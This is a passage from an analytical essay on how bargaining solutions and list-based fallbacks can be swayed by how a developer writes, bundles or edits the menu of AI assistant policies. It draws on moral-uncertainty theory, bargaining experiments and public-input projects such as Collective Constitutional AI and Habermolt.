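Nobody would fund the rat research, since both theories rank it below the cash transfers, but listing it can still change which project is funded. Suppose the grant-maker has equal confidence in the theories and uses the worst listed values as the fallback. Without the rat research, the fallback is (10,0), and the Nash solution funds disease eradication, with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the rat research lowers the fallback to (−50,0). Disease eradication now has gains of 65 and 9, a product of 585, while the cash transfers have gains of 60 and 10, a product of 600. The Nash solution therefore funds the cash transfers, and the outcome's value under the all-species theory falls from 15 to 10 because the list now includes a proposal which that theory values at −50 (own calculation).

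Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider Nash's IIA disputable, but they find a weaker condition compelling. Roughly, the choice should not change when options are added or removed that are worse than another option for some theory and better for none. With a fixed fallback, all three solutions satisfy this condition (own derivation). When the fallback depends on the list, they suggest preserving the condition by taking the worst values among undominated options only. The rat research then drops out of the calculation, and the disease program is chosen again.

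### What the remedy leaves open

The health assistant example shows how much this remedy helps. The table gives the Nash outcome under four fallbacks, both for the menu of a, b and c, worth (10,0), (0,10) and (7,7), and for changes to that menu. One fallback, the uniform draw, picks every listed policy with equal probability. Two of the changes add a new policy, either a faulty assistant that invents medical facts, worth (0,−10), or a version of a that also tells users to ignore their doctors, worth (10.1,−10) (own calculations).

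| Change to the menu | Fixed at (0,0) | Worst listed values | Random dictator | Uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Add an exact clone of a | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7.46, 5.92) |
| Delete b | (7, 7) | (8.5, 3.5) | (8.5, 3.5) | (8.5, 3.5) |
| Add the faulty assistant | (7, 7) | (7.14, 6.67) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Add the version that disparages doctors | (7, 7) | (7.14, 6.67) | (7.53, 5.78) | (8.01, 4.64) |

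Leaving dominated policies out of the calculation removes the effect of the faulty assistant, but not of the version that disparages doctors. Group 1 likes that version slightly better than anything else on the list, so no other policy dominates it. A developer can therefore still lower group 2's fallback by attaching something group 2 hates to something group 1 slightly prefers.

Deleting b is the most damaging move in the table, and the remedy does not prevent it either. Without b, the worst listed values are 7 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, so group 1's fallback already gives it as much as c would. With a fixed fallback, this deletion was harmless because of IIA, but the axiom does not apply when the fallback changes too.

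The egalitarian solution can react even more strongly. If the fallback uses the worst listed values, adding the faulty assistant moves the egalitarian outcome from c to a. Group 2 then gets nothing above its original zero, but its gain is now measured from a fallback of −10, so it counts as 10 points, the same as group 1's (own calculation).

### Clones that count

Adding an exact copy of a policy changes the outcome only when the fallback is a uniform draw from the menu. On the original menu, the draw is worth (5.67, 5.67), and all three solutions choose c. If the developer lists a second copy of a, the draw picks a with probability 1/2 and is worth (6.75, 4.25). The feasible set doesn't change, but group 1 would now gain only 0.25 points by moving from the draw to c, while group 2 would gain 2.75.

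If a is chosen with probability t and c otherwise, the gains are 0.25 + 3t and 2.75 − 7t. Their product is largest at t ≈ 0.155, which gives the Nash outcome (7.46, 5.92). The egalitarian solution equalizes the gains at t = 0.25. More copies move the outcome further (own calculations).

| Copies of a on the menu | Fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.67, 5.67) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
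| 2 | (6.75, 4.25) | (7.46, 5.92) | (7.52, 5.79) | (7.75, 5.25) |
| 3 | (7.4, 3.4) | (7.97, 4.73) | (7.97, 4.73) | (8.2, 4.2) |
| 10 | (8.92, 1.42) | (9.15, 1.97) | (9.15, 1.97) | (9.25, 1.75) |

With enough copies, the developer can bring the outcome as close to a as they like. Listing b no longer guarantees group 2 a payoff of 5, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee half of the largest possible gain over the fallback, and the copies have made that gain small. Merging exact duplicates before the draw would prevent this, but ten rewordings that users rate slightly differently would not be merged.

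A uniform draw is the easiest fallback to manipulate, even though it looks the most neutral. The three solutions therefore protect against decoys and clones only if the fallback does not vary with the list.

### Entitlements as a fallback

A fallback can be justified by what each party is entitled to. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) treats a person's moral theories as traders, each owning a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The fallback is what happens if each trader spends its share as it likes. The paper then uses the Nash solution to choose among deals that improve on this fallback. If the resources can't be divided, each theory gets a proportional chance of making the decision, which is the random dictator again.

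In one of their cases, a donor divides her confidence equally between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If half the money goes to each theory's favorite charity, a fertility program and a contraception program, the effects cancel out and the value is (0,0). Giving all the money to a charity that supplies malaria nets is worth (3,3), and this is the Nash solution.

But the fallback still depends on which charities are on the list, and someone other than the two theories may have written that list. If someone removes the contraception program, which would not have received any money, the second theory's best use of its half is to buy nets. The fallback becomes half fertility program and half nets, worth (6.5, −3.5). No other division of the money is better for both theories, so that is also the outcome (own calculation).

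### Setting the fallback directly

A fallback can favor one side even if it doesn't depend on the menu. Suppose the developer launches an interim version of the health assistant, worth (6,2), and announces that it will stay unless the groups agree on something else. Both groups prefer c to this version, but on the menu of a, b and c, the Nash outcome moves from (7,7) to (7.57, 5.67), the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome to (7.81, 5.12) and the egalitarian outcome to (8.2, 4.2) (own calculations). All three outcomes shift in group 1's favor because it has less to gain from an agreement.

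Giving a group more weight in the Nash product offers it only limited protection against a bad fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very little weight still gets its favorite of two options if the fallback is far worse for the heavily weighted theory than either option, and not much worse for the lightly weighted theory than its less preferred option. Suppose the menu has only a and b, and the fallback is worth 0 to group 1. With equal weights, a wins outright once the fallback is worth −10 or less to group 2. If group 1 has just 1% of the weight, a still wins once the fallback is worth less than −990 to group 2 (own calculation). A developer who can threaten one group with a bad enough fallback can therefore steer the outcome without editing the menu.

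### Two decisions or one

Bundling raises a separate problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with a person called Jenny. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a fixed budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal confidence in two moral theories. The first cares mostly about where the money goes and slightly prefers killing one to letting two die. The second cares mostly about not killing and slightly prefers helping the homeless. The four combinations have these values:

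| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the two choices as one decision, all three solutions give (9,9), so the outcome includes each theory's preferred option on the issue that matters most under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this for the Nash solution, with the fallback at the worst undominated values, (−10,−10).

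If Jenny decides the issues separately, the Nash solution is a coin toss on each. The first theory has 19 points at stake over the money, and the second has 1. If the money issue is decided in the first theory's favor with probability p, the gains are 19p and 1 − p, and their product peaks at p = 1/2. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so any other stakes would give the same answer. The two coin tosses together are worth (0,0), so Jenny loses nine points on each theory by taking the issues one at a time. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also a coin toss on each issue.

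The egalitarian solution does much worse. Equal gains on the money issue require 19p = 1 − p, so p is 5%, and Jenny helps the homeless 95% of the time. On the other issue, she kills one person 95% of the time. Each theory gains 0.95 on each issue, and the total is (−8.1, −8.1), barely better than the fallback (own calculation). When a theory has a lot at stake on an issue, a small chance of getting its way is enough to give it the equal gain, so each theory nearly always loses on the issue that matters most to it.

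Maximizing the sum of the two theories' values avoids this. It selects extinction risk and letting two die whether the issues are decided separately or as a package (own calculation). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage of maximizing expected moral value, their main alternative to bargaining, provided that the theories agree that the issues are separable. But adding values across theories requires a common scale, which the Nash solution does not need.

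### Choosing which decisions go together

In Jenny's case, both theories want the package. With more than two issues, the way the developer groups them can favor one side.

Suppose the developer of the health assistant has three yes-or-no questions to settle, and the groups disagree on all of them. Winning on whether the assistant states medicine doses is worth 10 to group 1 and 2 to group 2. Winning on whether it suggests diagnoses is worth 10 to each group, and winning on whether it adds a reminder to see a clinician is worth 2 to group 1 and 6 to group 2. Losing a question is worth 0, values add up across questions, lotteries are allowed, and the fallback gives each group 0 (own example and calculations).

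| Questions settled together | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (11, 9) | (11, 9) | (8.17, 8.17) |
| Doses and reminders | (15, 11) | (14.23, 11.15) | (11.67, 11.67) |
| Doses and diagnoses | (11, 13) | (13.5, 10.5) | (11.5, 11.5) |
| Diagnoses and reminders | (13, 9) | (11.86, 10.14) | (9.67, 9.67) |
| All three | (13, 13) | (14.3, 11.7) | (13, 13) |

Under the Nash solution, a developer who sides with group 1 should settle doses and reminders together and decide diagnoses separately. Group 1 then wins on doses, group 2 wins on reminders, and a coin toss settles diagnoses. In a single bargain over all three questions, group 2 would win on diagnoses 70% of the time, partly to compensate for how little it gains from winning on reminders. Separating diagnoses removes that compensation and moves two points from group 2 to group 1, even though every policy is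 still available and the fallback is the same.

In this example, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both groups do best when they settle all the decisions together. Under the egalitarian solution, the groups gain equally in every bundle and therefore in total, so no way of bundling the decisions can favor one group over the other. Bad bundling can still greatly reduce what both groups gain.

When two groups disagree on every yes-or-no question, and the fallback is what each would get from losing them all, bundling every question into one package also guarantees that neither group does worse than with separate coin tosses, under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The coin tosses give each group exactly half of its largest possible gain, and both solutions give each group at least half (own derivation). The guarantee does not cover packages that bundle only some of the questions.

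### Kalai's step-by-step condition

The egalitarian result for Jenny seems to conflict with a well-known argument for that solution. Kalai introduced a condition under which parties can negotiate in stages without affecting the result, and the egalitarian solution satisfies it. In the form Rachmilevitch gives, let S be a feasible set inside a larger one, T, and write f(S, d) for the outcome from S with fallback d. As long as the first agreement leaves room for everyone to gain, the condition requires that

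f(T, d) = f(T, f(S, d)).

In other words, the parties may first solve the smaller problem and then use its solution as the fallback for the larger one.

Suppose Jenny decides the money first and leaves the other issue at its fallback. The equal gain of 0.95 moves the outcome from (−10,−10) to (−9.05,−9.05). Kalai's second stage covers the whole of T, so she can then choose again among all four combinations, including where the money goes. The highest point with equal gains is (9,9), the same as in the package. When she decides the issues separately, the first decision is final and she can only add the second to it, which gives (−8.1,−8.1) (own calculation). So the condition protects parties who can reopen earlier agreements.

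The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fail even then. If the first menu contains only the interim assistant, worth (6,2), both solutions choose it. The full menu then leads to (7.57, 5.67) under Nash and (7.81, 5.12) under Kalai–Smorodinsky, instead of (7,7). The plain egalitarian solution would choose (2,2) first and then (7,7), but only if the developer degrades the interim assistant until group 1 gets only 2 from it. If the developer launches it intact, the egalitarian outcome is (8.2, 4.2) (own calculations).

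Rachmilevitch derives the proportional solutions, which include the egalitarian solution, from a related condition. The condition applies when the parties know that the options in S are available but not yet whether the rest of T is. It says that they can always find an interim agreement that improves everyone's fallback and leaves the final outcome the same, whether S or T turns out to be available. Under the egalitarian solution, an interim assistant worth the same to both groups would work. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) shows that a weaker version of Kalai's condition is enough to derive the proportional solutions if small changes in the feasible set have small effects on the outcome.

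In *Bargaining with an agenda* (2004), O'Neill, Samet and colleagues study parties who take up issues one after another, as in annual labor contracts. Each agreement covers all the issues raised so far and becomes the fallback for the next. As the steps become very small, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path of agreements. Their solution depends on the order of the agenda, which they take as given, but not on its timing. Kalai's condition is much stronger, because it requires the same final agreement whatever smaller problem the parties begin with. If a solution doesn't meet that condition, someone who controls the order of the issues may be able to influence the result.

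### How large should the bargain be?

In principle, Jenny should treat her whole life as one decision, with every plan for every contingency as an option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that this is the most fundamental way to describe her problem but consider it completely impractical. They see no privileged way to divide the problem into smaller ones, so they want a theory to give much the same answer under many different divisions. The Nash solution does not, which is one of their two main reasons for tentatively preferring to maximize expected value. They softened this verdict in the 2024 version quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, where they judge the bargaining approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

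Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, regards the difficulty as practical. A student torn between AI safety and global poverty has both a career and donations to allocate. If these were decided separately, each would be split between the two causes, but half a career in each field is unlikely to achieve much. The student's two moral views would do better to negotiate over both decisions at once, perhaps agreeing on a career in one field and larger donations to the other. Plant adds that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and that this is no reason to fall back on simplistic rules. This explains why parties want larger bargains, but not how many decisions a bargain should include.

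Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a limit they call decisionism, under which a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a normal life in one sitting, but almost anyone can choose among Jenny's four combinations. Jenny should therefore treat them as one decision and choose (9,9). They are cautiously optimistic about this answer, although its details depend on what it means to be able to decide something.

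This test would require very large bargains for an AI developer, which can adopt a rulebook covering hundreds of questions in a single decision. Twenty yes-or-no questions already produce more than a million packages, too many for any group to rate one by one. If the questions are separable, each group can rate each question separately and add up the scores. If they interact, as they would if reminders mattered more once the assistant stated doses, someone has to decide which combinations the groups will rate.

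Decisionism also takes as given which questions are ready for a decision. A developer who has not yet drafted a rule on diagnoses can truthfully say that nobody can decide that question today, settle doses and reminders first, and so gain the two extra points for group 1.

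## Should a policy that nobody chooses affect the agreement?

If the developer removes policy a from the menu of a, b and c, the Nash solution still chooses c, but group 1's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 7 to 5.38, even though neither solution would have chosen a. The two solutions differ because Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which removing a policy that wasn't chosen can't change the outcome. Theorists have disputed that axiom since the 1950s.

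### The case for ignoring losing policies

Nash defended the axiom in 1950 by imagining that the bargainers narrow their own options. Suppose two rational parties would accept c as the fair bargain from the full menu. They should then also be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside a shorter list that still contains c, since this commits them to less than accepting c does. After that promise, they have only the shorter list to bargain over, so c must be the fair bargain from it too.

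This argument is partly circular. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, group 1 would refuse to promise not to pursue *a*, because it would lose 1.62 units by promising. Anyone who thinks group 1's share should depend on *a* will find that refusal reasonable.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, offer a simpler intuition. If bargainers would agree on an option when it has many rivals, they should still agree on it when some of those rivals are removed. A single person with a settled ranking chooses this way, and by Peters and Wakker's theorem, a rule satisfying IIA selects outcomes as if the bargainers jointly had a fixed way of comparing them. Two groups with opposed values have no such joint ranking, so IIA is a strong assumption about how they negotiate. It is more attractive for an arbitrator, because a developer who tells group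 2 that c is a better compromise than b can give the same reason next month, even if other options have been added or removed.

IIA also has a practical advantage, since it makes decoys such as the treatment-plan assistant useless.

But even a defender of IIA has to let one unchosen outcome, the fallback, affect the agreement. Without a fallback, neither group's utilities have a natural zero. On the menu of a, b and c, symmetry and efficiency still select c. If we then delete a, divide group 1's utilities by 7, and subtract 7 from group 2's before dividing them by 3, policy b becomes (0,1) and c becomes (1,0). The menu is symmetric again, so the outcome must be a coin toss between b and c, although IIA requires c. With the fallback at (0,0), the contradiction disappears, because the same rescaling moves the fallback to (0, −2.33) and the problem is no longer symmetric (own derivation).

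If policy a should not count, the usual reason for still counting the fallback is that either group could bring it about by refusing to agree, while group 1 could never bring about a alone.

### Aspirations and bargaining chips

Luce and Raiffa argue in *Games and Decisions* (1957) that what people can hope for affects what they will settle for, which gives a reason to care about policy *a*. Steinerberger cites the book as an early source of criticism of IIA. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the argument has roughly the same merit for moral theories as for people.

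Without policy a, policy c gives group 1 its highest possible payoff. Group 2 still gets 7 out of a possible 10 under c, so it can reasonably object to being the only group that compromises.

A related argument treats unchosen policies as bargaining chips. On the full menu, group 1 gives up three units by not insisting on a, and group 2 gives up three by not insisting on b. After the deletion, only group 2 gives anything up. On this view, removing a policy that one side could have insisted on strengthens the other side. Suppose the groups must choose the length of the assistant's answers, from one paragraph to five. Group 1 wants long answers, group 2 wants short ones, and the groups are equally strong. Three paragraphs is the natural compromise. If the assistant can't write more than three, many people would expect the groups to settle on two, although three is still available (own example).

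The problem with this argument is that a bargaining chip has value only if its holder can use it. Policy a needs group 2's consent, and it gives group 2 only what it would get without an agreement. Group 1 therefore can't threaten to impose a, and its real threat, refusing to agree, is equally strong whether or not a is on the menu. Giving up a is also not much of a sacrifice, because group 2 had no reason to accept it. If such sacrifices earned compensation, group 1 could gain more by proposing ever more extreme policies and then dropping them.

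The sacrifice would be more substantial if group 1 were entitled to decide some of the time, as under a random dictator, because it would then have a real chance of getting policy a. But that entitlement is a reason to raise group 1's fallback, and the Nash solution can then reflect it without giving up IIA.

### Real possibilities and listed ones

Whether group 1 is wronged when policy a disappears and the group's payoff drops to 5.38 depends on why a disappeared. The debate over IIA often confuses whether a real possibility should count with whether a possibility should count because someone wrote it down. To separate these questions, the table shows the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome calculated in two ways, once from the best result each group could really have had and once from the best result on the developer's list (own calculations).

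| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky, real best results | Kalai–Smorodinsky, best results on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer could build a but lists only b and c | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (5.38, 7.69) |
| A new law forbids a, and the developer lists only b and c | (7, 7) | (5.38, 7.69) | (5.38, 7.69) |
| Nobody could build a, but the developer lists it with b and c | (7, 7) | (5.38, 7.69) | (7, 7) |

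In the first case, group 1 has a legitimate complaint whichever side of the debate one takes. Luce and Raiffa's argument is about what a group could attain, and group 1 could still attain 10. It loses 1.62 units because the developer changed a document. Group 2 has a similar complaint in the third case, where it loses 0.69 units because of a policy that was never possible.

Only the second case divides the two sides. Group 1 can point out that the law didn't change c, which both groups would have accepted the day before. Group 2 can answer that c was a compromise but is now group 1's favorite. Which answer sounds better probably depends on how one tells the story. If the developer had been about to launch c when the law passed, taking 1.62 units from group 1 looks arbitrary. If a had been illegal all along, nobody would have thought of c as a concession by group 1, and giving group 2 some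 chance of b looks fair. IIA requires c in both versions, while the aspiration argument requires giving group 2 some chance of b in both.

Someone who accepts the aspiration argument should therefore apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula using an estimate of each group's best real result, preferably from someone who did not write the list, rather than relying on whatever list the developer supplies. This estimate is difficult to make for an AI system because nobody has a complete inventory of possible behaviors. IIA makes it unnecessary, which is a good practical reason to prefer IIA even if real aspirations matter in principle. Under IIA, however, the developer can still withhold a policy that would have won.

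### Dominated policies

Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weaker principle, independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives, dominated options should not affect the choice. More exactly, if a menu shrinks but the fallback and the Pareto frontier (the set of undominated points) stay the same, and the old outcome is still available, it must remain the outcome.

Suppose the developer adds a policy worth (8, 4) to the menu of a, b and c. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of c and a one-third chance of a gives (8, 4.67), which is better for group 2 and no worse for group 1. The new policy is therefore dominated (own calculation), so adding or removing it must not change the agreement. Someone who thinks aspirations should count can accept this, because a dominated policy never raises the best result either group could get.

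Some ways of maximizing expected moral value violate the principle because they put moral theories on a common scale by equalizing the spread of each theory's values over the available options. Suppose the grant-maker has equal confidence in two theories and divides each theory's values by their range. Without the rat research, both ranges are 10, and disease eradication scores 2.4 against 2 for cash transfers. Adding the rat research widens the all-species range to 70. Disease eradication then scores 1.11 and cash transfers 1.14, so the grant-maker switches to cash transfers, even though both theories rank the rat research below them (own calculation). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread over the Pareto frontier only, as they do for the fallback. They also discuss "broad" versions, which measure it over all possible options. Those versions don't depend on which proposals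 applicants submit, but they would still have to exclude dominated possibilities.

The principle does not help group 1 when the developer removes policy a from the menu, because a is on the frontier and removing it changes the frontier. The extreme policies that can move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome are also on the frontier, so the principle does not apply to them either.

### Hens, taxes and equal money

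Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms on 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each round, two anonymous participants had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat freely in a chat box. The hens laid eggs, which earned the participants real money. Most sessions had 12 rounds, which differed in how many eggs each side's hens laid, how many hens each side got without an agreement, and whether one side owed a 66% tax once its earnings passed a limit.

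The tax shrinks the feasible set, but Navarro and Veszteg set the threshold so that the untaxed Nash outcome remained available, which makes the tax irrelevant in Nash's sense. In the opening round, both sides had the same hens and the same fallback of 30, and 86% of pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo divided the hens equally. Another round differed only in that one side paid tax on earnings above 75. If the tax applied only to the excess, it cut the most that side could earn from 120 to about 90, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the taxed side 66 hens and the other side 84 (own calculation). The overwhelming majority again chose 75 each.

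Across all rounds, an irrelevant tax cost the taxed side an estimated 2.6 units of money, an effect significant only at the 10% level. In two rounds, the tax ruled out the equal-money split that pairs tended to choose without it. In those rounds, the taxed side lost about 11 units and the other side gained about 10. Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the data support both IIA and individual monotonicity.

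This supports IIA less than it seems to, because most of these participants just wanted equal earnings. When one side's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that side 50 hens and the other 100, so that each earned 100. A rule of equal earnings satisfies IIA whether or not the people who follow it have any view about irrelevant options. It also violates scale invariance, which is why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly. Some participants accepted less than their fallback for the sake of equality, which happened in 53% of agreements in one round.

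### Contracts that nobody signs

Galeotti and colleagues tested directly for menu effects. In their first experiment, 272 participants each played 22 games, changing partners after every game. Each pair saw two or three contracts, such as 40 points for one person and 60 for the other, and had 120 seconds to chat and click on the same contract. If they failed, both got nothing. Pairs could not use lotteries. The second experiment repeated some games and added new ones, with about 128 pairs in most games.

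They tested two effects known from consumer research. In a *compromise effect*, more pairs agree on an existing contract after an added one makes it the middle option. In an *attraction effect*, more pairs agree on an existing contract after the addition of one that is worse for both people. Under IIA, adding a contract should never make an old one more popular. The table gives the share of all pairs that agreed on the target, the contract that the addition was supposed to help.

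| Original contracts | Contract added | Target | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40,60), (60,40) | (80,20) | (60,40) | 46% → 55% | 46% → 54% |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (120,40) | (65,55) | 75% → 88% | 72% → 81% |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (55,45) | (65,55) | 75% → 88% | 72% → 89% |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (50,50) | (65,55) | 75% → 73% | not run |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (30,130) | (40,120) | 18% → 18% | not run |
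| (40,120), (60,60) | (120,40) | (60,60) | 92% → 91% | 88% → 90% |

The increases in the top three rows are significant at the 5% level in both experiments (one-tailed tests). At most about 5% of pairs chose the added contract in those games.

The aspiration argument could explain the first two rows. Adding (80,20) raises the first person's best result from 60 to 80 and moves the single-contract version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from a tie to (60,40). Adding (120,40) moves it from (40,120) to (65,55) (own calculations). The argument can't explain the third row, because (55,45) is worse than (65,55) for both people and changes neither person's best result, yet adding it made (65,55) more popular. Those pairs violated even the weaker principle that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find compelling.

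When an equal split paid both people well, nearly everyone took it and decoys made no difference, which fits Navarro and Veszteg's finding that an irrelevant tax hardly mattered. Decoys could move pairs toward the less unequal contract, but no decoy in either experiment significantly raised agreement on the more unequal one. A partisan developer could therefore use decoys to build agreement on a fairly balanced policy, but this evidence gives little reason to think they could do the same for a lopsided one.

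### From behavior to fairness

An arbitrator could not defend the shift in the third row to the person who lost by it. That person gets 55 points instead of 120 because someone added a contract that both sides considered worse than (65,55). People can be influenced by an irrelevant option without thinking it should influence them, and neither experiment asked participants what would be fair.

The likely cause of the effects is also missing when a formula makes the choice, because a formula doesn't need to get two people to settle on the same contract. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a decoy helps two people with conflicting interests do this by making one contract stand out. In line with this, pairs in the first experiment agreed about 13% faster when a decoy created a compromise and about 9% faster when the decoy was dominated.

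The experiments also don't show that IIA is a sound standard of fairness. The participants mostly wanted equal money, and the groups in the running example have no money to equalize. They disagree about how an assistant should talk to sick people, and nobody can observe that a 7 for one group equals a 7 for the other, the way two people can see that they will each receive 60 points.

The laboratory results matter most if the developer lets representatives of the two groups negotiate over a shortlist instead of applying a formula. Galeotti and colleagues point out that a manager on a hiring panel could add a weaker version of a favored candidate to the shortlist, or a more extreme candidate who makes the favorite look moderate. They think the common guideline that panels should judge each candidate against the job criteria, and not against the other candidates, may be intended to prevent this.

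## Who has written the menus in real AI processes, and did it matter?

Several projects have asked people, or AI agents speaking for them, how AI systems should behave. In most of these projects, the organizers or their language models wrote or edited much of the menu. None used any of the three bargaining solutions to choose an outcome, although one used a score with the same form as the Nash product. Data from a large survey of approval for AI answers to political questions can be used to calculate how deleting a losing answer would change the outcome.

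### The public's statements and the organizers' edits

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organizations then trained a model on the resulting list of principles, or constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes each step at which someone could add or remove a candidate rule.

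The team seeded the list with 21 statements of its own, because participants in pilots without seeds had often made proposals outside the exercise's scope. Seven drew on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Others were deliberately controversial, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

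The team removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded statements where it could, which left 275. Removing nonsense is unlikely to change the outcome, but some of the statements removed as irrelevant were real proposals. For example, the team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. A developer could give it one, so the team was deciding which policies to treat as possible.

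To choose among the remaining statements, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was

(share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

This is a Nash product in which each group's utility is the share of its members who agree, and the fallback is zero agreement (own derivation). The groups count equally even if one is much larger. The shares don't measure how strongly people feel, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave no extra weight to principles people might consider more important.

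Huang and colleagues needed a whole constitution rather than the single outcome that a bargaining solution selects. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They explain that a list of similar length was more likely to work with the existing training method and easier to compare with the original, and they accept that no threshold was the "true" one.

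A statement needs support in both groups to score well, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The score is the product of the two groups' shares of support and cannot be larger than either share, so a statement that scored 0.723 had the support of at least 72% of each group. A statement supported by 95% of a group of 700 people and 10% of a group of 300 would have the support of almost 70% of all participants but score only 0.095 (own calculations). The score does not protect a minority within one of the groups in this way.

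Each statement's score depends on the votes for that statement and on how the software groups the participants. The software derives the groups from votes on the whole list, so adding statements can change the groups and therefore the scores of existing statements, which would violate IIA. Suppose the participants fall into four equal blocs. Everyone in the first two blocs agrees with statement X and nobody else does, while 40% of each bloc agrees with statement Y.

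| How the software groups the blocs | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| First with second, third with fourth | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| First with third, second with fourth | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Someone can therefore lift X above Y by adding enough statements that divide people along the second line, even if none of those statements enters the constitution (own example).

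Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their seed statements mattered much, since the final list was much longer and only the first few voters were more likely to see them. The voting data also suggest that regrouping voters would have made little difference for most statements. The median score was 0.70, and a statement that nearly everyone agrees with scores well however the software divides people. The risk would be greater for a question on which groups disagree, such as how frankly an assistant should answer health questions.

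Duplicates also matter more in a constitution than in a bargaining problem, because repeating an idea can increase its influence on training. Three people on the team therefore merged similar statements by hand and resolved their disagreements by consensus. This prevented duplicates, but it left some principles with wording nobody had voted on.

To test the effect of the public's list, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and math. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model declined to answer. The choice of constitution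 therefore affected behavior, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of who proposed the principles from the effect of how the team selected them, because the two constitutions differed in both.

### When models write the candidates

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an AI mediator that drafts candidate group statements from participants' opinions and critiques. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators. Participants judge the statements, but a model determines which compromises are put to them.

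No central author writes the menu on Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built. An AI agent interviews each user and then deliberates on the user's behalf. Any agent may add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and all the agents rank the candidates. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which elects the statement that beats every other in two-way majority contests. If no statement does, the method compares chains of such victories.

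Candidates can arrive at any time, so existing rankings may not include the latest one. Until the agents next review the deliberation, the platform puts the new candidate at the median rank in every existing ranking. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can decide the outcome. Suppose three agents have ranked statements X, Y and Z as follows, and the platform then inserts a fourth statement, N, in second place in each ranking.

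| Agent | Before | After N arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | X, N, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | Z, N, X, Y |

N now beats each of the other statements by two votes to one, although no agent has considered it (own example). The agents can correct this later, but someone who closed the deliberation at that moment would get N as the outcome.

Low and colleagues also compared their method with nine others. In one, a single model wrote the group's statement directly from the opinions. In some others, the agents ranked a fixed pool of candidates instead of writing their own. Two language models judged the results for ten deliberations. No method was best at producing both statements the agents would recognize as their own and statements a policymaker could act on. Who writes the candidates therefore seems to matter, although such a small test, judged only by AI, is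 weak evidence.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents also represented people, but a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted the policies. In the first experiment, agents representing simulated people discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents, and the Policy Writer revised a draft after each round. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round.

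The researchers wanted a task with persistent disagreement, so they chose four priorities in advance and asked participants to divide a budget among them. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent rules for personal data, curbs on government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. A group could give a priority anything from nothing to the whole budget, but it could not fund something the researchers had left out.

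This approach produced real conflict, and the outcome depended on more than people's preferences. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, an agent moved the budget closer to its person's wishes if that person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence.

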